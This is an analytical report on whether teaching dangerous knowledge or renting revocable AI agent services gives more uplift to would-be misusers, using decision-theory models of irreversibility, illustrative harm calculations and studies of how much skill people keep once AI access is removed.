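# Knowledge that cannot be recalled and AI services that can be cut off: which is the more dangerous help to give a possible misuser?

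## Two kinds of help, and what can be taken back

An AI system can help a person do harm in two ways: it can teach them how, or it can do the work for them. People keep what they learn, but a company can cut off their access to a system that runs on its computers by closing their account. This may make teaching the more dangerous kind of help, though the speed of a system that does the work may outweigh it. Both kinds of help are matters of misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring civilisation down, attributes the harmful aim in misuse to the user, while the system may follow its instructions perfectly. In misalignment, by contrast, the system's own behaviour departs from what people intended.

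Someone who wants to find software flaws that would let an intruder in can learn to do so unaided, by taking a course or questioning a chatbot for months, or can learn nothing and rent an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Until recently the renter would have got little for the money. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a programme to secure critical software, explains that many flaws had survived for years because only a few skilled experts could find them. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws by April 2026, nearly all without human steering. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

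The person who took the course holds transferred knowledge, which is information or skill that they can use after the AI system is gone. The renter uses a hosted service, an AI model that the provider runs on its own computers and the user reaches over a network without holding a copy. Revocability is the provider's power to end a user's access to a capability after granting it.

The comparison is part of a wider argument over whether AI that strengthens human abilities is safer than AI that acts by itself. *How to prevent the AI apocalypse*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, traces the first idea to W. Ross Ashby's "intelligence amplification" of 1956 and Douglas Engelbart's proposals of 1962, and recommends systems that complement people by doing what people do badly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety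 concerns grow as people cede control to the system. But many people doubt that autonomy is the main worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found eight speakers who regard AI systems as tools without a will of their own and therefore think the danger lies with the humans who direct them. The more pessimistic speakers partly share the concern about humans but differ on whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it.

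The risk of misuse complicates the case for making people more capable. Someone who intends harm can do more of it with greater ability, so it can seem safer to offer them a system that keeps the ability on a company's premises.

### Uplift and its baseline

Either kind of help matters only so far as it changes what someone can do. The usual word is uplift: the increase in what a person can accomplish, here for harm, because of help from an AI system, compared with what they could do without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the assisted person's capability as a function:

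$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI system contributes, and $X$ is any outside access the assisted person has. The formula is not quantified, and it allows for assistance that adds nothing, but it makes the contrast easy to state. Teaching raises $C_{\text{user}}$, while renting supplies $C_{\text{AI}}$ and leaves $C_{\text{user}}$ roughly where it was. When the provider closes the account, the person loses $C_{\text{AI}}$ and is left with whatever $C_{\text{user}}$ has become in the meantime.

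Any claim of uplift needs a stated baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with three baselines: novices who had none, experts, and the models working alone. In security, the baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating tricks that get around a model's safeguards measures "capability gain" by how far a trick takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Its worked example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A trick that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same output rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

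Knowledge that cannot be recalled can still lose its value. Somebody who knew about Log4Shell before the public did still knows about it, but that knowledge is now of little use because defenders have fixed the flaw. General skill at finding flaws lasts longer, because it can still be applied to other programs after one is fixed.

### Access, capability and harm

Talk of "taking back" a service conflates the user's access, the user's capability and the harm already done. A ban directly affects only access. The provider closes the account, and the user can no longer send instructions to the model.

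Capability is what the user can still accomplish after a ban. It returns to its old level only if they learned nothing, saved nothing and cannot get an equivalent service elsewhere. For example, someone who got a list of flaws from an agent before losing their account still has the list. A ban therefore reverses capability only sometimes, and estimating how often requires evidence about what users keep and where they go.

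Harm is the hardest of the three to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes by what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be put back exactly |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost |
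| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or makes up for the effect |

Their scheme requires three things for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deliberate disclosure to outsiders therefore counts as irreversible, even if someone deletes the message a minute later.

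The scheme is meant for deciding when an agent may act without asking its owner, and the paper does not discuss banned attackers. Applied to an attack, it explains why a ban repairs so little. The provider that closes the account ordinarily has no copy of the victim's earlier files and no right to write to the victim's machines. The attacker is an outsider who has seen whatever the agent took. A victim with good backups may get the files back, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Restoring a file can also erase later work, which happened every time they restored a saved copy of a file that another person had since edited.

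They also labelled 536 real tools that agents can call, and classed 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. These labels are drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, and only 75 of those ratings matched the draft. Where they differed, Sufi's ratings mostly put the tools in less recoverable classes, so the draft does not seem to overstate how irreversible the tools' effects are.

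Cutting off access to a rented AI agent can protect future victims, but it can't undo harm already done. Data the agent has already taken is just as stolen as data taken by a person whom an AI taught to break in.

### Four combinations

Arguments on this subject tend to compare a knowledgeable human with an AI service that someone can switch off. Those are two of four cases, because the help can be advice or action, and either a provider hosts it or the user holds it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, counts as help the user holds.

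| | Hosted by a provider | Held by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A chatbot that explains how to find flaws. The provider can end the lessons, and the user keeps what they have learned. | Skill already in the user's head, or an open-weight chatbot on the user's own computer. The provider can withdraw neither. |
| Action | A rented agent that finds the flaws. The provider can stop it in the middle of a task, though completed attacks stay completed. | An agent that runs on an open-weight model. Its developer has no means of stopping it. |

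A provider can cut off access to a chatbot that only advises, just as it can cut off access to an agent that acts. An agent running on an open-weight model is no more revocable than a textbook. The familiar comparison between a knowledgeable human and a rented agent changes both the kind of help and whether it can be revoked, so either could explain any difference in danger. To isolate the effect of revocability, one has to compare the same agent in hosted and downloaded form.

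Both distinctions in the square are less sharp than they look in a table. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) describes seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. The change from hosted models to held ones comes in the middle of that range, where users go from querying a model through an interface to downloading it. Downloads are available first to approved users and then, at more open levels, to everyone. Brammer's working group concluded, partly from expert judgement, that the risk of malicious use rises with access.

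There is also no sharp line between advice and action, and much depends on the tools a model has. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that an agent can carry out a malicious instruction only if it has the means to act, such as tools for sending email or cryptocurrency. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the move from text generators to agents with tools as a shift from the risk of wrong information to the risk of harmful action. A hosted model that writes an attack program for the user to run falls between the two, because the provider can refuse to write another program but the user still has the first.

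The two kinds of help can also combine. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that Mythos will be weakest on software unlike what it saw in training, such as industrial control systems and the built-in software of medical devices. An attacker who knows one of those fields could make up for that weakness and use the model to do more than they could alone. The attacker's knowledge would then be part of what makes the rented agent dangerous, and a ban would take away the agent but leave the knowledge.

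### Information hazards and structured access

The literature on the risks of sharing knowledge is older than the literature on the risks of AI agents. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information need not be a full set of instructions. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, is a "data hazard". A bare idea, such as using fission to power a bomb, can be enough for someone prepared to work out the details. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points out which of many public facts is especially dangerous, because an adversary's difficulty is often knowing where to look. An AI tutor could pass on all of these in one conversation, and a filter would have almost nothing to detect in the last case.

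Bostrom quotes Robert Oppenheimer's 1947 remark that the physicists had known sin, "a knowledge which they cannot lose". Oppenheimer meant guilt, but the phrase also fits technical knowledge. Bostrom's typology has a separate entry for something close to the rented agent. In an "information infrastructure misuse hazard", a system works exactly as specified and serves a harmful purpose. Bostrom catalogued these hazards without ranking them. He ended with two opposed responses, to choose more deliberately which knowledge to promote or to commit firmly to free inquiry, and did not say which was better.

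Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned the contrast into advice for AI developers. An AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can offer the tool while keeping the file. Shevlane calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argues against relying only on choosing which information to release. No amount of "how to" information, such as weapon blueprints, lets people do only good things, because they either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it as they like. Whoever gives out information also cannot later revoke it, which is serious when nobody can forecast a technology's effects, and recipients can pass it on to people the giver would never have chosen. A developer with a cloud service can watch how people use it, shut out those who break the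 rules and withdraw capabilities that turn out to be harmful.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane ties this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. Developers who host a model themselves can learn about its effects while they can still withdraw access. In *Structured Access*, he acknowledges that this arrangement gives AI developers power, which is why he wants it placed within a wider framework of governance. He also notes that users might train a copy on a hosted model's outputs, and suggests query quotas as one check.

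Shevlane was writing about information that describes AI systems, such as code and trained parameters. Only part of the argument applies to information that an AI system gives out. Advice is as hard to recall as code and as easy to forward. But the clean separation of tool from information fails for a hosted chatbot, because every useful answer gives the user some "how to" information. The provider still controls the tool but loses control of more information with each such answer.

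### Two rival conclusions

One conclusion is to permit the service and withhold the knowledge. Providers will misjudge some users and some capabilities, and with a hosted service they can correct the error by closing the account, narrowing what the model will do or tightening who gets in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the companies that supply general-purpose models have far more leverage over misuse than the businesses that deploy agents, because they decide when to release a capability and who may use it. Anthropic has organised access to its advanced security capabilities along these lines since October 2026, with three tiers for professionals who qualify. Knowledge cannot be taken back once it has been taught. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of a choice that can still be reversed when better information arrives, and on this view only the service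 has it. The argument depends on the provider's ability to notice misuse early and keep a banned user out.

The opposite conclusion is to permit the knowledge and withhold the autonomous service, because the service does more harm before anyone stops it. A learner has to study, practise and then carry out each attack, and may give up or get caught first. An agent removes most of that delay. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview turns newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks, which could leave defenders far less time to install the fix. If the provider needs a day to notice, a ban comes too late for the people already attacked. This argument also has a weakness, because nobody can stop the learner, who may be slow at first, from going on for years.

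A moral argument often accompanies this second conclusion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through another person's free action. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. This is a judgement about blame, and the teacher could still cause more burglaries. The document lists reversibility separately, as part of a harm's severity.

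Anthropic draws the line differently in different fields. For its model Claude Fable 5, it set out to allow security education and textbook material while blocking the automatic generation of attacks and the search for flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It expected to keep blocking much professional attack work until it had better ways to restrict access to users it could trust. For chemical and biological weapons, the knowledge itself is off limits. Anthropic does not want its models to give real help towards mass killing even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high.

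## The formal argument: when being able to undo a permission matters

The case for permitting the service and withholding the knowledge rests on an argument that economists first made about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a wild area or preserve it, and who will later learn more about what the preserved area is worth. A planner who preserves the area now can still develop it later, but one who develops it now cannot undo it. The prospect of learning more therefore counts in favour of waiting, even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

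Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Someone who expects better information before their next decision should take a more reversible position today. People seem to behave this way, too. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's result in the choices of laboratory subjects.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a forest that a planner could turn into farmland. If the planner waits, keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. A planner who waits can therefore keep the forest if it proves valuable, for 320, and clear it otherwise, for 140. A planner who clears it at once gives up the chance of 320.

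An irreversible act can still be justified. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's own warning that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, and that the planner then weighs the reduced benefit against the costs in the usual way.

### A permission that lasts two periods

The same reasoning applies to a decision about AI. Suppose a provider can permit one kind of help for two periods. Permission brings a benefit $b$ in each period. With probability $q$, the help is harmful and causes a loss of $H$ in each period. The provider learns whether it is harmful at the end of the first period. Refusing is worth zero.

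Teaching is an irreversible permission. If it proves harmful, the harm runs through both periods:

$$V_{\text{irreversible}} = 2b - 2qH$$

A provider can withdraw a hosted service after a bad first period, and should do so whenever $H$ exceeds $b$. The second period then brings a benefit if the help was harmless and nothing if it was not:

$$V_{\text{revocable}} = b - qH + (1-q)b$$

The revocable permission is worth more by

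$$V_{\text{revocable}} - V_{\text{irreversible}} = q(H-b)$$

which is the chance that the permission was a mistake, multiplied by what the provider saves by ending it.

With $b=1$, $q=0.1$ and $H=15$, the irreversible permission is worth $-1$ and the revocable one $0.4$, so the provider should permit the help only if it can withdraw it later. With the same $b$ and $H$, irreversible permission makes sense only if the chance of harm is below $b/H$, or about 6.7%, while revocable permission makes sense up to $2b/(H+b)$, or 12.5%.

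Withdrawing the permission does not undo the first-period loss of $qH$, which therefore appears in both formulas. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that "irreversibility" is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. Here, the provider can reverse only the permission.

The comparison so far assumes that both kinds of help do equal harm, which people who worry about autonomous services deny. If the service does twice the harm, with $H=30$, the service is worth $1 - 3 + 0.9 = -1.1$, slightly worse than the $-1$ from teaching, so the ranking reverses. The two are equally bad when the service's harm is 29, which is $2H-b$ with $H$ set to the harm from teaching.

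So in the two-period case, because the permission can be undone, the service can be almost twice as harmful as the knowledge before it becomes the worse thing to permit. This margin grows with the number of periods the help would run. If it would run for ten, and the truth still became known after the first, the service could do harm of up to 141 a period before it became the worse thing to permit. Most of the argument therefore depends on how long the knowledge would go on doing harm after everyone had seen the mistake.

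### What waiting is worth

The provider could also refuse for now and decide again in the second period. The value of waiting depends on whether the provider learns anything in the meantime. The table gives the value of each policy at three levels of harm, with $b$ and $q$ as before.

| Policy | H = 8 | H = 15 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible permission now | 0.4 | −1 | −4 |
| Revocable permission now | 1.1 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
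| Wait, and learn the truth anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is easiest to see in the first column. A provider that forgets about future information goes ahead, because it compares 0.4 from irreversible permission with 0.2 from waiting, while one that expects to learn the truth values waiting at 0.9 and waits. Fisher and Hanemann define quasi-option value as the correction the forgetful provider needs, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The OECD chapter measures the value of waiting against the best immediate commitment, which gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Under either definition, it is not an extra benefit to add at the end, because a correct calculation of the value of waiting already includes it.

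The second column is less favorable to hosted services. A revocable trial is worth 0.4, but if the truth will come out anyway, waiting is worth 0.9 because it avoids the trial's first period, which loses 0.5 on average. The trial is the best policy in that column only if nobody can learn about the harm without it.

It is unclear how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing early came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. The Costa Rican result seems the more useful warning for AI, because a provider that misjudges a service's harm by a factor of two makes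 an error as large as the whole advantage of revocability in the two-period example.

### Where the information comes from

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI disagree about this last point. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that some of the industries that have adopted AI cannot switch back if a disaster comes. It is then best to adopt slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster. They also assume that damage grows with capability, so a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. The fear of autonomous services rests on a similar idea, that whatever makes the service useful also makes its misuse worse.

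Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm is revealed only through real use. His formula for reversible adoption is the revocable formula above with a discount on the second period. In his model, adopting at full scale can be worthwhile even when the first period will probably bring a net loss, because use reveals the harm and the planner can then stop. Even irreversible adoption can be worth starting on a small scale to learn about the harm.

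The older literature already covered this complication. Fisher and Hanemann call it "dependent learning" and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where only drilling will show how much there is. They thought such cases were not typical, since biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

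Misuse of AI falls somewhere between the forest and the oil field. Researchers can learn something before anyone grants permission, by running controlled tests of how much a model helps novices before its release. But a test with volunteers cannot reveal which criminals will turn up or what they will think of doing. Real use reveals that, and does so much better for a service than for teaching, because the provider of an agent can see what the agent does. Someone who has taken lessons may not use them for years, and the provider cannot watch when they do. Teaching is therefore hard to take back, and evidence that it should be taken back is slow to appear.

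### Known exceptions

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, later showed that the irreversibility effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice that nobody can reverse. This is because information is useful only to someone who still has a decision to make, so the prospect of learning more can only make keeping the decision open more attractive.

Choices of degree are harder. Epstein writes $J(x_1, \xi)$ for the best result someone can expect after a first choice $x_1$, given their later beliefs $\xi$. If the slope of $J$ with respect to $x_1$ is convex in those beliefs, the prospect of better information raises the best first choice. If the slope is concave, that prospect lowers the best first choice, and if the slope is neither, the effect depends on the information. He applied this test to a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for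 roads and found, as expected, that the more the planner will learn, the less land they should pave at first.

In Epstein's model, a person who divides their wealth between spending and saving may save less when better information about investments is on the way. This is surprising because money spent is gone, so the irreversibility effect would seem to recommend saving more. People who readily trade spending in one year for spending in another do save more. But people who want steady spending save less, because the better information will also make them better off later, and they can spend some of that gain now. The dividing line is a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1.

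Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar condition for products that may turn out to be toxic. The prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back on them early only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence here means, roughly, how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone save for it.

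Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the effect fails less often than these results suggest. They argue that some conditions in the literature are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They accept two exceptions. One involves a benefit function of a shape that economists rarely use. The other is Epstein's saver who wants steady spending. Their simulations suggest that the effect fails in this case because the saver is unwilling to trade spending in one period for spending in another, rather than because of risk aversion itself. The effect holds if a planner simply adds up benefits over time, with or without a discount.

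These exceptions do not apply to the two-period example, because the choice is all-or-nothing and the benefits are added together. They could matter for the decisions providers actually face, which are often about how much detail a model should give or how many people should have access. They could also matter to someone who thinks no number of good years makes up for one terrible one.

Refusing may also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where postponing action keeps money available for other uses but allows warming that nobody can undo. A hospital that cannot get a security lesson or a flaw-finding agent may be attacked, and a later change of policy will not recover its patients' data. When both permission and refusal can do lasting damage, the irreversibility effect alone does not settle which to choose.

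### A simple model of how long harm lasts

The two-period example assumes, not quite accurately, that knowledge keeps doing harm at full strength over the whole time horizon and that a ban is final. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* sensibly points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and depends partly on how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, likewise treat irreversible damage to a lake as the extreme case of slow recovery, where recovery takes longer than the planning horizon.

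The following model allows for this. It is an illustration made for this report with invented numbers, and is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter.

Suppose that a person with dangerous knowledge does harm at a rate of $h_K$ a year to begin with. The skill fades or goes out of date at a rate $d$ a year, but the person also teaches others, which adds to it at a rate $t$. The harm then shrinks at the net rate $d-t$, and adding it up over all future years gives

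$$\text{Harm from knowledge} = \frac{h_K}{d-t}$$

This works only if $t$ is below $d$. If people pass the skill on as fast as they lose it, the total has no limit.

A user of a hosted service does harm at a rate of $h_S$ a year while they have access. Each spell of access lasts $1/m$ years on average before the provider ends it. A banned user gets back in, here or somewhere equivalent, with probability $p$, so the average number of spells is $1/(1-p)$. After the last ban they may still do harm with what they kept, the residue, which adds $R$:

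$$\text{Harm from the service} = \frac{h_S}{m(1-p)} + R$$

Suppose the learner does 1 unit of harm a year, and the skill fades at a rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose also that the service is twenty times as harmful while access lasts, and that a ban comes after one month on average, so $m$ is 12 a year.

| Case | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, never taught onward | 5 |
| Knowledge, taught onward at t = 0.1 | 10 |
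| Service, banned users never return | 1.67 |
| Service, two thirds of banned users return | 5 |
| Service, 80% of banned users return | 8.3 |
| Service, nobody returns, residue R = 4 | 5.67 |

With a permanent ban, the service does a third as much harm in total as the knowledge. It does harm at twenty times the rate, but only for a month, whereas the harm from the knowledge takes years to fade.

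However, this advantage shrinks as banned users become more likely to regain access. If the chance of re-entry rises from zero to two thirds, the two kinds of help are equally harmful, and at 80% the service is clearly worse. Records of account bans give some idea of the real figure. If the provider detected misuse in a day instead of a month, the chance of re-entry would have to reach nearly 99% for the service to do as much harm as the knowledge.

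A residue above 3.33 is enough on its own to reverse the order, even if nobody ever comes back. A residue of 4, for example, could represent a user who learned so much from watching the agent that they leave with four fifths of what the learner knows. In that case the service has also taught them, so the provider has permitted both kinds of help at once. Experiments on what people can still do without the AI bear on how likely this is and on how fast skill fades.

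The starting rates are probably the most doubtful simplification. They should be averages over everyone who gets the help, including those who never use it. If only one learner in five got far enough to act, the harm from knowledge would fall from 5 to 1, below the harm from the service at its best. Using a rented agent takes much less persistence, so fewer of its users would drop out.

### Fast projects and slow ones

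In the model, harm occurs at a steady rate, as it might from someone who commits fraud every week. A ban works well against such a user because there is always later fraud to prevent, but it works much less well against someone who needs the service for a single task.

Suppose that the time to cut-off follows an exponential distribution, which means that the provider is equally likely to catch the user in any hour, however long they have been at it. If the average is $\tau$, a project that takes a time $T$ escapes interruption with probability

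$$P(\text{finish}) = e^{-T/\tau}$$

With an average of one month, the chances are as follows.

| Length of the project | Chance of finishing before the ban |
|---|---|
| Three hours | 99.6% |
| One week | 79% |
| One month | 37% |
| Three months | 5% |

Revocation stops 95% of three-month projects but almost no three-hour ones. The provider would have to reduce the average time to cut-off to a little over four hours to have an even chance of interrupting a three-hour task. Some attacks that Claude Mythos Preview can build already belong near the top of the table.

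Two assumptions make the bottom of the table look better than it should. The first is that a ban ends the project. A user who has saved their work and regains access after 80% of bans will finish a three-month project 55% of the time, if each return is immediate. The second is that the user needs the service until the end. Someone who uses it for a week to get a plan, then spends months carrying the plan out by hand, has finished with the service long before the provider notices anything. The relevant length of a project is therefore how long the user needs the AI.

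This limits how far the irreversibility argument applies to catastrophes. In the two-period example, the advantage of a revocable permission comes entirely from the second period, so if the help does all its harm in the first, the ability to revoke is worth nothing. The more dangerous help is then whichever kind makes the catastrophe more likely, and that may be an agent that works in hours, even though its provider can switch it off. Revocation protects against slow projects and repeated harm, but protection against a single fast attack has to come earlier, from a model that refuses the request or a provider that checks who the user is before granting access.

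### What the argument takes for granted

Being able to stop later is valuable only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, repeats an older caution from research on business strategy that a series of decisions amounts to a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a limit to the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. A fast catastrophe removes the limit on the loss. Whether the other two conditions hold for a hosted service depends on four premises: someone notices the misuse, the provider acts on it, the banned user has no substitute, and the knowledge being compared with the service is not already public.

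Detection is the easiest to put into the formulas. If the provider notices harmful use only with probability $s$, and otherwise leaves the service running, the advantage of revocability shrinks from $q(H-b)$ to $sq(H-b)$. With $b=1$, $q=0.1$ and $H=15$, the service is worth permitting only if $s$ is above about 71%. If $s$ is 50%, permitting the service is worth $-0.3$, so the provider should refuse.

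Poor detection also misleads providers. In Gans's model, a provider that sees no harm in the first period should lower its estimate of the risk, because harm would probably have been visible. If it catches harmful use half the time, its estimate of the chance of harm should fall from 10% to about 5.3%. But skilled attackers hide their activity, and where the real detection rate is close to zero, the provider learns almost nothing from seeing no harm. If it is reassured anyway, it may relax its limits when it should not.

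A provider that notices misuse may still fail to act. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that private firms adopt technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it does to society. The same incentive applies to withdrawal. If the provider's revenue from a service equals the benefit of 1 and the harm is 15, a provider that considers only its own profit will withdraw the service only if it bears more than a fifteenth of the harm. Providers have little reason to hesitate over closing one criminal's account, since they lose almost no revenue by doing so. They have more reason to hesitate over taking a profitable capability away from every customer because a few misuse it, and this is the case in which the power to revoke would be worth most.

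Substitutes weaken the argument in a more complicated way, because their effect depends on when they appear. If an equivalent service or an open-weight model appears after the provider has granted access, a ban prevents little because the user can switch to it, which corresponds to a high $p$ in the harm model. If the substitute was available from the start, the original permission added little danger, since the user could have used the substitute instead. A provider that cites a rival product to argue that its own service adds no risk can't consistently claim that its bans keep people safe.

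The probabilities of the three conditions on the service roughly multiply. If each condition (the provider notices, the provider acts, and the user has no alternative) holds 90% of the time, all three hold together about 73% of the time. The value of the service in the two-period example then falls from 0.4 to 0.02, so almost none of the case for permitting it remains, even though each safeguard is only fairly reliable.

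Under the premise about public knowledge, teaching counts only for the uplift it gives. In the harm model, if more than two thirds of the harm from knowledge would have happened anyway, the harm that teaching adds falls below 1.67, and the service becomes more dangerous even if no banned user returns.

Public information also varies in how easy it is to find and learn. A fact may sit in an obscure journal where nobody with bad intentions would have found it, and Bostrom calls the risk of pointing it out an attention hazard. A patient tutor may likewise take someone through material they would have given up on alone. Applying this premise therefore requires asking how many people would have learned the information without the AI, and how soon, not just whether it is on the internet.

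## Experiments: what people can still do when the AI is taken away

The formal argument assumed that once an AI system has explained something, the person knows it for good. But people can follow an explanation, finish the job and remember little of it. In that case a ban takes away most of the help, even though the help was only advice.

In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran an early large test of this, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. They gave data science problems to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had never programmed or knew only the basics. Half the consultants had GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, and brief training in using it. The other half received training in using ordinary web resources. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail them on its own.

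Among the 487 who finished both tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. On coding, they scored 14 points below professional data scientists, while the others scored 63 points below. Everyone then answered five technical questions without AI, and the consultants who had used GPT-4 did no better than the rest. The paper's title compares AI to an exoskeleton because the wearer loses the added strength when they take it off.

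The test was limited, with only five questions. One asked for the chance of three heads in a row, and learning to clean up a dataset in Python wouldn't necessarily help a consultant answer that. The comparison group had also worked on the same tasks, so both groups may have learned something. Even so, it is hard to believe that the consultants could keep much of their 49-point advantage without the AI.

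### What retention does to the sums

Suppose that a person who loses access keeps a share $r$ of the ability that the AI gave them. The two-period example set $r$ at 1 for teaching and at 0 for a hosted service. If the provider closes a harmful user's account after the first period, and the user carries on with a share $r$ of the harm and the benefit, then permitting the advice is worth

$$V_{\text{advice}} = V_{\text{revocable}} - r\,q(H-b)$$

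With $b=1$, $q=0.1$ and $H=15$, this comes to $0.4 - 1.4r$. Advice people keep in full is worth $-1$, as before, and advice they forget entirely is worth 0.4, the same as the service. The advice breaks even when $r$ is about 29%. Below that, the provider has reason to permit it, because it can take most of the advice back.

These values of $b$, $q$ and $H$ are invented, but experimenters can measure something close to $r$. In the consultants' trial, it was near zero.

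### Practice with the answers at hand

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, moved the test to school mathematics, where they could measure learning with an exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes how nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised in one of three ways. Some used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest used their usual materials, such as the textbook.

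GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students lost access, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had any AI. The researchers suspect students had used it as a crutch. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

In terms of misuse, the tutor's success was modest. Its students more than doubled their practice scores, then did roughly as well alone as students who had practised without AI. The hints protected learning, but there is little sign that students gained more skill from them than they would have from ordinary study.

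Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after about ten minutes of help. In their first experiment, 354 adults worked through fraction problems online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". After twelve problems, the sidebar was removed without warning and three more problems followed. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%.

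The researchers acknowledge that part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. In the control group this removed people who could not do fractions, but in the AI group such people could submit the AI's answers and stay in. The rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, screened everyone on easy problems beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%. The loss looks real, but the second experiment is the better guide to its size in arithmetic.

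People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so the hint-seekers may have been more diligent to begin with, although the groups had scored about equally on the easy problems.

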